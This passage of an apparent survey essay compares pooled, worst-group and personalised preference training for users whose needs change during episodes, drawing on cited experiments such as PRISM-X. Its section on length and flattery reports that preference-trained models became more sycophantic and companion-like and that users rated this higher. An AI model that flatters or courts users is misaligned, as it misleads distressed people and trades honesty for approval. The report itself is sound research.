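| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
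| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

For group B, MaxMin-RLHF beat pooled training on 10:1 data by 10 to 15 points. However, according to the paper, the clustered raters were evenly divided between the two groups, so the closest comparison is pooled training on 1:1 data. The gain over that is only 2 to 8 points, and with 50 evaluation prompts, differences that small could be due to chance. These 2024 results also come from simulated raters whose tastes never changed. The algorithm sorted all of them correctly after four rounds, but real raters may be much harder to sort.

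The third step is also a problem for preference data, though not for bird photographs, because comparisons determine only the gaps between scores and can't show which group has the lowest reward. A developer has to choose a common zero and a common unit for all the groups, and can't check that choice against the data.

### When the group is very small

MaxMin-RLHF works less well when the minority group is small, which is the case this view is about. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an earlier MaxMin-RLHF experiment in which the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted concise ones. The minority's results got worse as its share of the data fell, and the two groups came close to parity only once the minority made up about 20% of the data.

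This happens because splitting the raters leaves the minority's reward model with only the minority's data. In the standard analysis, the bound on a reward model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a tenth of the data makes the bound about three times as large. Mukherjee and colleagues instead learn a common set of features from everyone's comparisons, then give each group its own weights on them. This raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. The person with the official letters is in an episode 10% of the time, which is below the 20% mark, though that mark comes from a single small experiment.

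Recent tests also suggest that maximising the minimum may not be the best way to help the worst-served group. *APPA* (2026) compared several rules for combining the rewards of groups from different countries. Training on the minimum gave fairly even results across groups, but an adaptive rule left the worst-served group better off. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies another obstacle. The starting model may already favour the majority, in which case the penalty for drifting from it pulls the tuned model back towards the majority's tastes. The paper therefore gives majority and minority users separate starting models for the penalty.

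How large must a majority be before its preferences settle the whole pooled ranking? Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that a share above

$$\frac{m-1}{N+m}$$

is enough. Here $m$ is the number of possible responses. To find $N$, take each pair of responses that the groups rank differently, count the responses the majority places between them, and keep the smallest count. With two responses the threshold is one half. In the version of the letters example with eight extra responses, $m=10$ and $N=0$, so the threshold is 90%. That is exactly the share of ordinary days, which is why A and B tied.

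Lin and Brown also prove that pooling preserves unanimous preferences. If every group prefers safe behaviour to unsafe behaviour, the pooled reward model also scores safe behaviour higher. The danger is therefore limited to needs that conflict. A reply that got the deadline on a letter wrong, for example, would lose both on ordinary days and in episodes, so it would still lose after pooling.

### A simulation of preference averaging

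Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested reward models on 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters. One group preferred concise answers, another detailed ones, and a third technical ones. The researchers compared a pooled reward model with three models, each trained on one cluster of similar comparisons.

| Agreement with the group's choices | Pooled | Separate models |
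|---|---|---|
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The result illustrates the view but is weak evidence for it. Each of the three groups had 20 raters, so there was no majority, and the experiment can't show what happens to a rare group. The pooled model did worse than guessing overall, so it was an easy baseline to beat. After the split, the so-called majority had the worst result. The researchers held out a quarter of the raters for testing. If they drew evenly from the three groups, each had only about 80 test comparisons, so the narrowing of the gap could easily be chance. The reward models were simple logistic regressions, and nobody trained a language model on their scores.

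Separating raters who want incompatible things made their choices easier to predict. But each simulated rater kept the same preference throughout, so we can't draw conclusions from the study about people whose needs change.

### Disabled people do not form a fixed group

Disability researchers agree that averages hide people, but many doubt that sorting people into fixed groups solves the problem. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, argues that disability takes too many forms to be treated as a variable with a few values. Impairments differ in kind and severity, they often change over time, and one person can have several. A dataset may contain too few people with a particular condition for a model to find any pattern, and developers may discard those people's data as noise. Testing a model's treatment of disabled people as one group can conceal discrimination against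 a subgroup, such as screen reader users, but testing every subgroup is impractical.

Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* that a gesture-recognition system could work well for someone in the morning and badly for the same person in the afternoon, because fatigue and the timing of medication may affect how they gesture. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

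Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, has spent several decades asking people what they need to thrive and participate fully. Her essay for University Affairs, *The tyranny of the average*, describes a plot of their answers that she calls the "human starburst". About 80% of the points cluster in the central 20% of the space, and the other 20% are scattered increasingly far apart across the rest. She argues that statistical findings are accurate for the average person, less accurate further out, and wrong at the edges. She makes the same point with a bullseye diagram in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* (2024).

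If she is right, the people a model serves worst may have little in common except their distance from the centre, and no single group label would fit them. The essay gives a reason to doubt group averages, but it includes neither the data behind the plot nor any measurement of an AI system, so it doesn't show how often those averages mislead.

Treviranus also chaired the committee behind *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a voluntary standard from Accessibility Standards Canada. The standard uses a legal definition of disability that includes conditions "permanent, temporary, or episodic in nature". It defines "statistical discrimination" as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average, and states that proportional representation in the data cannot fix it.

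Organisations that follow the standard must report an AI system's performance separately for people with disabilities. They must also get these people's informed consent before making AI-assisted decisions about them, and offer an equivalent alternative. The reporting clause doesn't require a comparison between a person's good and bad periods. The consent rule applies to decisions about people, so it may not cover the pace or tone of a chatbot's answers.

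British law also focuses on the individual. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, explain that the UK's Equality Act covers recurring conditions and requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for a disabled person's circumstances. Equal average results for disabled and non-disabled users would not be enough to meet that duty.

### Grouping states, or grouping people

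The official letters example shows how important the choice of groups is. Response A is brisk and complete, and response B is paced. Suppose first that the developer knows how useful each response is in each state.

| How the developer forms groups | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| By state: ordinary | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| By state: episode | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Worst state** | **0** | **0.75** |
| By person, if everyone has episodes 10% of the time | 0.72 for everyone | 0.755 for everyone |
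| **Gap between people** | **0** | **0** |

The worst-group rule picks response B if the groups are states. But if the groups are people, and response A fails each of them in 10% of episodes, comparing people shows no gap, so a fairness audit based on that comparison would pass A.

Real populations probably lie in between. Suppose half the users have episodes 20% of the time and the other half never do. Response A is then worth 0.64 to the first half and 0.8 to the second, and an audit would find a gap of 0.16. This gap is a useful warning, but it is much smaller than the 0.8 drop each affected person experiences when an episode begins.

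MaxMin-RLHF would not help even these users, because it learns from votes. People with episodes 20% of the time still choose A in 80% of comparisons if they make no mistakes. The other half always choose A. Both groups' reward models therefore rank A first, and so does the minimum of the two. Sorting raters into groups does not account for changes within each rater.

Treating moments as the unit would solve that problem, at least in theory. A developer could group comparisons by the rater's state at the time, and the reward model for the episode group would rank B first. This would protect rarer needs than a perfect average could. If episodes took up only 5% of conversations, A would have the higher average, but B would still win under the worst-group rule.

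That protection can greatly reduce average utility. If the only choice were between A and a response C worth 0.3 in both states, the worst-group rule would pick C and cut average utility from 0.72 to 0.3. The rule doesn't account for how rare the bad state is or how much everyone else gives up. Defenders can reply that the measured losses in the image and text experiments were only a few points, but nobody has measured the loss for episodes.

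### Finding groups without labels

Developers seldom know who was unwell when they rated a response. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, protect groups that nobody has labelled. Their method considers every distribution $Q$ within a certain distance of the data $P$, and minimises the loss under the worst one:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\,D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big], \qquad r = \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\Big)^2$$

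The chi-squared divergence $D_{\chi^2}$ measures the distance, $Z$ is a data point, and $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group the developer wants to protect. In effect, training gives extra weight to the data points the model currently gets most wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the result is an upper limit on the loss of every group whose share is at least $\alpha$.

The proof doesn't require a group to be a set of people. If the loss in the letters example is 1 minus the utility and $\alpha$ is 10%, the worst distribution for A consists entirely of episodes, with a loss of 1, while the worst for B consists entirely of ordinary days, with a loss of 0.25. The method therefore chooses B without needing labels for which moments were episodes. But it does need data on how badly each answer failed, which preference comparisons don't record.

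If developers apply the method to comparisons, a high loss means only that the model gave a vote low probability. The vote might come from someone in an episode or from someone who clicked the wrong button, and the method gives both extra weight. Hashimoto and colleagues note that their bound is tighter when losses differ more between groups than within them. The method would therefore work best for episodes that produce large, consistent failures, and worst for those that mainly make a person's ratings erratic.

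Waiting to address the harm can make it worse, because users who get bad results tend to leave, which removes their data from the next round of training and makes the model worse for similar users who stay. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy. Random fluctuations gave one group an advantage, and after 500 rounds the data contained almost nobody from the other. Something similar could happen within a person. Someone who finds a chatbot useless during episodes might use it only on ordinary days, and the developer would still count them as a loyal user. This is speculation, but it could be tested with usage data.

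### Labelling moments: noise and privacy

The alternative is to label moments directly, by asking raters how they are or by having software guess. Labelling errors matter a great deal when the state is rare. If a detector catches every episode but also flags more than one in nine ordinary conversations, most of the conversations it labels "episode" are ordinary. With error-free votes, A then wins most comparisons in the "episode" group, and that group's reward model ranks A first. The worst-group rule would then have no group that favoured B.

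Noisy ratings cause problems even when the group labels are right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that if one group's data are much noisier than the others', worst-group training can fit the noise. People who are exhausted or frightened may well give noisy ratings.

Labels also expose people. Trewin cites a field experiment in which job applicants who disclosed a disability got 26% fewer positive responses from employers, although the disability was unlikely to affect their work. A record of when someone was in crisis could be more damaging than a record of a diagnosis. Accessibility Standards Canada warns that disability data are often distinctive enough to identify the person and therefore need stronger protection. Binns and Kirkham describe a related conflict in UK law. Equality law may in practice require automated decisions to take disability status into account,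 but data protection law can restrict that use.

Software that infers a person's state could spare them from having to disclose it, but under the Canadian standard, organisations are not to use AI tools for "emotion analysis" of people with disabilities. The clause makes no exception for protective uses, though its drafters may not have had these in mind, since it appears under the heading of discriminatory profiling.

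## The view that models should learn each person's preferences

Worst-group training still produces one model for everyone. Advocates of personalisation would instead adapt the model to each user. Someone who needs paced answers would then get them without slowing anyone else down.

### The case against the average user

Gârbacea (2026) objects in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooled training serves an "average user" who may match no real person. She compares this to making one shoe size for everyone. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct, and the 40% get a worse product. These losses add up, so someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that doesn't match their preferences on any of the three.

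She draws some support from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. She concedes that the theorem does not apply directly to RLHF, and uses it to make the looser point that every way of combining conflicting preferences involves a value judgement.

She proposes "bounded personalization", in which style, tone, length and level of expertise can vary freely between users. Sensitive topics, vulnerable people and emotionally charged situations call for safeguards. Factual accuracy and safety-critical information must stay the same whatever a user prefers. Users should be able to see, correct, override and delete what the system has learned about them, and the system should ask when it is unsure. The person with the official letters falls into the first two categories, because the pace of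 an answer is a matter of style, but the person may be vulnerable just when the pace needs to change.

Gârbacea answers six objections. One is that pooled models already satisfy most users, and she replies that those users have never tried the alternative. Another is that personal models cost too much, and she points to S-LoRA, which serves thousands of small add-ons to a model from a single graphics processor. She proposes bounded personalisation to people who want shared standards, and she denies that developers must choose between personalisation and better general capabilities.

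Her answer on manipulation is weaker. Critics fear that a model with a detailed profile of someone could exploit their weaknesses. She replies that imposing majority tastes on everyone is also manipulation. That may be true, but it is much milder than exploiting a particular person's fears. Her safeguards are a better answer to the objection than this comparison.

The remaining objection, which matters most for people whose needs vary, is that a model that follows preferences may become erratic if those preferences shift with mood and context. Gârbacea answers that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others, such as how much information someone wants, should depend on the situation, and that a good system would treat the two differently. She also writes that "any static preference model" will miss the effects of urgency and stress. She wants systems that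 adapt to the current message, the session and the long term, and says the main difficulty is telling stable signal from "transient noise". But an episode is not noise just because it is transient, and a system that smoothed out everything short-lived would remove the information the person most needs it to keep.

### How a model learns one person's preferences

One method gives each user an embedding, a learned list of numbers that the language model receives ahead of the prompt, as if it were a few extra words. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, build the embedding for user $i$ as $e_i = e_0 + o_i$, where everyone shares $e_0$ and $o_i$ is that user's own offset. They train the embeddings and the language model together with a personalised form of DPO. For a prompt $x$ where user $u$ preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, define

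$$\Delta(u) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

Training then minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\sigma(\Delta(u)) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta(0))\big]$$

The first term attributes the choice to the user who made it, and the second attributes it to a generic user, numbered 0, so that the model can respond sensibly to new users. Users can also supply a written description of themselves, which the model takes as input along with the embedding.

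Li and colleagues tested the method on ten annotators of Reddit summaries, with simulated preferences. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. This was correct, since an empty summary is the shortest possible, but it also shows how far a model can extrapolate from a consistent preference. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries, the personalised models beat ordinary DPO in 62% to 66% of 76 test cases. GPT-4o judged each case while playing the part of the user. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so the real margin is smaller than it looks.

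Embeddings need a fair amount of data from each user. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, reduce the amount by learning a small set of reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_B$ from everyone's comparisons, and describing each person only by the weight they put on each one:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{i,b}\,R_b(x,y), \qquad w_{i,b}\ge 0,\quad \sum_b w_{i,b}=1$$

For a new user, the developer freezes the reward functions and fits only the weights, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss on that user's comparisons. The table shows how often the resulting model correctly predicted new users' choices.

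| Dataset | Comparisons from each new user | One pooled reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Annotators of Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

A ten-point gain from about four comparisons is impressive, but these figures measure how well a reward model predicts choices. Bose and colleagues note that researchers using offline datasets cannot ask the original users what they think of newly written answers.

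Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep the weighted sum and learn a good starting point $w_0$ for the weights. They split each training user's comparisons into two parts. An inner loop adapts the weights to the first part,

$$w_i = w_0 - \alpha\,\nabla L_i^{\text{first}}(w_0)$$

and an outer loop adjusts $w_0$ and the reward functions so that the adapted weights predict the second part well. A newcomer then needs only a few small steps from $w_0$. The outer loop gives extra weight to users whose choices remain hard to predict after adaptation, much as worst-group training does for groups. People with episodes might well be among them. But if their two states call for opposite choices and the prompts look the same, no single $w_i$ can fit both, and extra weight in training will not help.

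A fourth method stores no parameters for individual users. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read a few of a person's past choices and predict the next one. In the simplified version they analyse, the predicted chance that the person picks the second response of a new pair is

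$$\sigma\Big(\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j\,d_j\Big)^{\!\top} U\,d_q\Big)$$

where $d_j$ is the difference in features between the two responses in example $j$, $z_j$ is +1 or −1 depending on which one the person chose, $d_q$ is the difference for the new pair, and $U$ is a matrix learned in training.

They prove that this model can mispredict some people however many of their choices it sees. The sum in the inner brackets levels off as a person's preferences get stronger, and one fixed matrix cannot correct for this for everybody. Response times, which Echenique and colleagues also used, remove the problem in theory, because the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to the strength of the preference. In a simulation with people unlike those in the training data, adding response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69% to 88%. With 16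 examples each from real people choosing between food gambles, accuracy rose from 63% to 71%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably, and slow choices during an episode would distort this method's estimates too.

### When personal preferences are learnable

The evidence for personalisation is more mixed than these results suggest. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, cites other work in which non-personalised models often did as well or better, and asks what has to be true for personal data to improve decisions.

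Kang's model is close to LoRe's. User $i$ has a vector of weights $\lambda_i$, and values response $a$ to prompt $x$ at $\lambda_i\cdot\phi(x,a)$, where the features $\phi$ are the same for everyone but unknown at the start. The answer depends on whether users are diverse enough that their weight vectors together cover every direction in $\phi$ that could change which response is best for someone. This holds if the matrix $\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i\lambda_i^\top]$ has full rank, which means that for every direction, some users give it nonzero weight.

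If the condition holds, a simple learner that keeps refitting its estimates and favours the highest-scoring responses loses only a limited amount of reward in total, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the worst-case loss of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. Kang's proofs assume that each user's best response beats the next best by some minimum margin. In a simulation with ten users and 400,000 rounds, nearly all the losses came early.

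To see why diversity helps, suppose $\phi$ has two parts, completeness and pace. If every user weights them two to one, the system can learn the blend from their comparisons but not the separate parts, so it cannot predict which response would suit somebody who needs pace above all. Episodic needs may cause a similar problem before any personal profile exists. If people seldom rate responses during episodes, few comparisons will weight pace heavily, and the shared features may represent it poorly. Kang does not study this case, since each user in the model has one fixed set of weights.

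### One person's history still averages two states

Suppose the person with the letters has their own reward model, trained only on their data. If they choose without error, 90% of their comparisons still favour the brisk response A over the paced response B. The best-fitting score gap is $\ln(90/10)$, about 2.2, the same as under pooled training, so the chatbot still gives A in every episode.

LoRe's weights illustrate the problem. Suppose one reward function gives A four points for completeness and B none, and another gives B four points for pace and A none. The person cares only about completeness on an ordinary day and only about pace in an episode. The weights that best fit their whole history are about 0.77 for completeness and 0.23 for pace, which don't describe the person in either state. Gârbacea's complaint about the average user also applies to an average of one person's days.

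When the system learns from only a few comparisons, the outcome depends on when the person makes them. If four comparisons are scattered over several months, there is a 66% chance that none comes from an episode. The chance rises to 90% if the person makes all four in one sitting. Someone who signs up during an episode would do better in this example, because their profile would permanently favour B, which has the higher average utility.

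Most of these methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same, which causes problems for people whose needs vary. Bose and colleagues call the weight vector "inherent to the user". Li and colleagues look up the embedding by user ID, so the same person gets the same one every day. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, a 2026 Apple paper by Wang, Peters and colleagues, acknowledges that preferences are not stationary. But its method places users in preference groups and judges each new response by how far its reward lies above or below the average for that group's whole history. Sun and colleagues also write that one person's preferences can change. Their method handles this better than the others in principle, because a developer can swap the examples without retraining anything. A reward model given only choices from earlier episodes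 could predict what the person needs in the current one, provided the system received a signal indicating which examples to use.

As with pooled training, the failure is avoidable if the person writes differently in an episode, since all these reward models read the prompt.

A developer could instead fit two sets of weights for each person, one per state. The shared reward functions would help, because the system would learn what good pacing looks like from other people's episodes. But personal data would be scarce. LoRe used nine comparisons for each new simulated user. To get nine from episodes, a developer would need about 90 comparisons from this person, each labeled with the state they were in when they made it.

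### Following a change, or switching back and forth

Some methods do account for preferences that change over time. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts DPO by giving older comparisons less weight. Standard DPO weights old and new data equally, so after a sharp change it treats the new preferences as noise and keeps fitting the old ones. In the paper's experiments, the adapted version did much better than standard DPO when preferences drifted strongly, and equally well when they drifted little or not at all.

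Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, update the model from ordinary conversation, without asking for ratings. After the user replies to an answer, the method shows the model that reply $o$ and recalculates how likely each token $y_i$ of the answer would have been. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The learning signal for each token is

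$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation up to the answer and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that token. If the user replies "I said YES or NO only", the extra words in the answer become less likely in hindsight, so training discourages them.

Another language model played a user who liked concise, casual answers. The tuned model beat its starting version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. In a separate run, the researchers reversed the simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its behaviour. The model could also learn three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

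This is good evidence that a model can follow a lasting change, and Kleine Buening and colleagues present the ability to unlearn outdated preferences as a strength. But when episodes recur, the person will need the same preferences again, and a model that has unlearned them must relearn them each time. If the person sends 20 messages during an episode, a method that takes around 50 messages to adapt may still be adapting when the episode ends.

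Weighting recent data more heavily has a similar lag. Suppose the person rates one pair a day, and a rating loses half its weight every seven days. Ratings from a new episode outweigh the earlier ones only after a week, so a shorter episode ends while the earlier ratings still count for more. Discounting old ratings faster shortens the delay but bases the profile on only a few ratings.

The effect is clearest when the system refreshes the profile every week from the previous week's choices alone. If an episode lasts one week, the person gets brisk answers throughout it and paced ones in the ordinary week that follows. Every row of the table uses the utilities from the running example and assumes that episodes take up 10% of the time.

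| How the chatbot chooses | Average utility | Utility during episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed profile, always A | 0.720 | 0 |
| Weekly refresh, one-week episodes | 0.715 | 0 |
| Weekly refresh, two-week episodes | 0.758 | 0.40 |
| Weekly refresh, ten-week episodes | 0.792 | 0.72 |
| Always B | 0.755 | 0.80 |
| Right response in each state | 0.800 | 0.80 |

With one-week episodes, updating is slightly worse than never updating. It becomes better as episodes lengthen, because the lag takes up less of each one and a ten-week episode begins to resemble a lasting change. But even with ten-week episodes, updating serves this person less well during the episodes than always giving them B.

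To serve people with recurring episodes well, a system would have to keep both sets of preferences and recognise quickly which one applies. LoRe's formula and Li and colleagues' embeddings do not rule this out, but their experiments do not attempt it, and Kleine Buening and colleagues report only a single reversal. Storing these profiles would also raise the same privacy problem as labelled episodes. Gârbacea warns that a system can infer health conditions even from seemingly harmless style preferences.

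The simplest version may be to let people write the rule themselves. Li and colleagues' method already accepts a written description, and Gârbacea wants users to be able to set preferences that take precedence over learned ones. The person with the letters could write, while well, "If I say it's a bad day, give me one step at a time." They wouldn't have to make 90 comparisons, and the software wouldn't have to infer their health. But they would need to know their own pattern in advance and be able to say so when they're having a bad day.

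## The view that one shared model is enough

Someone who writes their own rule for how a model should respond on their bad days doesn't need a model trained on their ratings, because any model that can follow instructions can follow that rule. People who think one shared model is enough apply the same reasoning to everything else a conversation reveals. If a message shows that the writer is struggling, a capable model can change its answer at once, without a stored profile or earlier data from that person.

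### Pooling averages over what the conversation leaves out

Because a reward model reads the prompt, it doesn't have to find one response that suits every user, only one that suits the people who would send this particular message. For a prompt $x$, a pooled model learns the win rate

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(A \succ B \mid x, z)$$

where $z$ is the hidden context, here an ordinary state or an episode. The weight on each state is $P(z \mid x)$, which is how common the state is among people who send $x$, and this can be very different from how common it is overall. If the text gives the state away, one weight is close to 1 and there is almost nothing left to average.

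*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about its own pooled model. Users' preferences differ partly with what they ask, so a model trained on everyone's choices together can learn which kind of answer suits which kind of prompt.

A shared model has advantages over a personal one when needs come in episodes. Someone having their first episode benefits from what other people preferred during theirs. The model can adapt to the first message that reveals the episode and return to normal just as fast, without the lag of updating a profile. It also doesn't require anyone to keep a record of when a user was unwell.

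### What a cue is worth

So far, the person with the official letters has written the same kind of message in both states. Suppose instead that a cue, such as "I can't take this in", appears in 60% of their messages during episodes and 5% of their ordinary ones. Episodes still account for 10% of conversations, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{episode} \mid \text{cue}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.06}{0.105} \approx 57\%$$

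Without the cue, the chance of an episode falls from 10% to about 4.5%. If raters choose without error, they prefer the paced response B in 57% of comparisons on messages with the cue, and the brisk response A in about 96% of comparisons on messages without it. A pooled model therefore learns to give B when the cue is present and A otherwise.

| How the chatbot chooses | Average utility | Utility during episodes |
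|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.720 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.755 | 0.80 |
| B only when the cue appears | 0.766 | 0.48 |
| Right response in each state | 0.800 | 0.80 |

Reading the cue beats both fixed responses on average and needs no personal data. It still falls 0.034 short of full knowledge, and 0.032 of that comes from the 40% of episode messages that show no cue, where the person gets a useless answer. If some people habitually show distress and others don't, those who don't will get useless answers in every episode.

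A more informative cue can lower utility during episodes. If the cue appears in 40% of episode messages, the best policy on average is to give everyone B, because an episode is still fairly likely when the cue is absent. If it appears in 60%, an episode is unlikely enough without the cue that A becomes the better choice when the cue is absent. Average utility rises from 0.755 to 0.766, but utility during episodes falls from 0.80 to 0.48. The best policy changes when the cue appears in about 47% of episode messages.

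False alarms matter as much here as they do when software labels episodes for worst-group training. If the cue appeared in 7% of ordinary messages instead of 5%, most messages containing it would come from ordinary days, and with error-free raters the pooled model would go back to always giving A.

Defenders can fairly reply that a conversation is longer than one message. If the cue appeared independently in each message, two messages would reveal 84% of episodes, and giving B if either contained the cue would raise average utility to 0.783. The model could also ask how much the person wants at once. But the independence assumption is generous, since someone who hides their distress in one message may well hide it in the next. These rates are also invented. Nobody seems to have measured how often real messages reveal an episode, which is a separate question from whether current models notice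 when they do.

### PRISM-X

The best evidence for a shared model comes from an experiment that brought people back to judge models trained on their own earlier ratings. About two years after the PRISM participants rated chatbot answers in 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 530 of them again, from 52 countries, and had each person compare four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.
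- The pooled model was the base model after further training, with ordinary DPO, on the PRISM participants' combined ratings.
- The personalised model had the same training data, but used Li and colleagues' personalised DPO to learn an embedding for each participant.
- The prompted model had no further training. Its instructions included either the participant's demographic details or a fuller profile written by GPT-4o.

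Each participant held four rounds of conversation, one on any subject, one on their values, one on a controversial topic and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening message, saw all four models' answers side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. They also stated how much they would pay for each model per week, though they didn't actually pay.

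| | Personalised | Pooled | Base | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite first answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to base | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rating, relative to base | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Weekly price, relative to base | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

The pooled model achieved three quarters of the personalised model's rating gain over the base model. The remaining gap of 1.46 points out of 100 was statistically significant, but the gap in final first-place rankings was not, and the gap in favourite first answers was borderline. According to a statistical model fitted to the full rankings, a participant would prefer the personalised model to the pooled one 51% of the time.

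This is stronger evidence than most of the experiments in favour of personalisation, because many of those used language models to play the users. Kirk and colleagues tested this method by having GPT-4o play each participant. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, its top-ranked model matched the real person's 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Showing it the person's actual conversations raised this to 40%, but it then ranked the pooled model above the personalised one overall. The participants' own ratings and rankings of the same four conversations gave the same favourite only 69% of the time, and such inconsistency limits how much any personal model can gain.

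The results do not show that telling a model about a person makes its answers worse. The prompted models were small, and the researchers hadn't optimised the instructions. These models also wrote the shortest answers, and participants preferred longer ones.

### Length and flattery

First answers from the two models with further training averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 from the base model and 262 from the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model had no detectable advantage over the base model on first answers, while the personalised model kept a small one. Both kept part of their lead in the ratings after full conversations, with the pooled model 2.54 points ahead and the personalised model 3.26 points ahead.

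So on first answers, pooled training may have taught the model little more than to write somewhat longer replies. That would not suit someone who cannot manage a page of instructions. However, every model had instructions to keep its answers to around 50 words, so the experiment barely varied how much each message contained, which is the main difference between A and B.

Preference training also made the models more flattering. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations on scales from 1 to 10. The two models with further training scored 0.50 points higher than the others on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (presenting themselves as companions), and 0.46 higher on specificity. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations that scored higher on each of these traits. With length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating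 2.25 points higher, and each extra point of relationship-seeking with a rating 1.11 points higher.

Flattery also built up within conversations. More sycophantic messages from participants tended to get more sycophantic replies, and those replies predicted more sycophantic messages in the next turn. The effects were small, and the experiment included no follow-up to check whether flattery harmed participants.

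These findings complicate the case for a shared model. Such a model learns which answers suit which messages from what people reward in the moment, and people may reward the wrong things when they are distressed. Relationship-seeking was highest in conversations about emotional wellbeing. Personal training did not reduce sycophancy, since the personalised model had the highest average sycophancy score of the four.

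### Did people's preferences change?

In 2023, participants wrote a few sentences on how they wanted an AI system to behave. When they saw these statements again, 92% (488 of 530) agreed or strongly agreed that they still represented their preferences. This seems to favour a single model that doesn't track changes over time, especially since the share of participants who used AI daily had meanwhile risen from 5% to 32%.

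The agreement behind the 92% figure was looser than it appears. When participants could edit their statements, 47% did. Most edits were small, but some added rules that applied only in certain situations. The original question had also invited people to describe how the AI should adapt to different contexts, so a person could endorse "be gentle with me when I'm overwhelmed" in both years while needing gentleness for only a few weeks of each. The 92% figure is good evidence that people's general principles last, but it provides very little evidence about temporary changes in what they need.

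### Separating shared tastes from personal ones

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for personal preferences directly in the comparison data. Their method gives user $u$ the reward

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the list of numbers an existing reward model uses to represent a prompt and response, and $V$ holds a few reward directions that all users share. The weights $\bar w$ describe the population as a whole, and $\delta_u$ describes how user $u$ differs from it. LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, uses a similar structure but doesn't allow negative weights. Allowing them makes it possible to represent a user who dislikes exactly what another likes.

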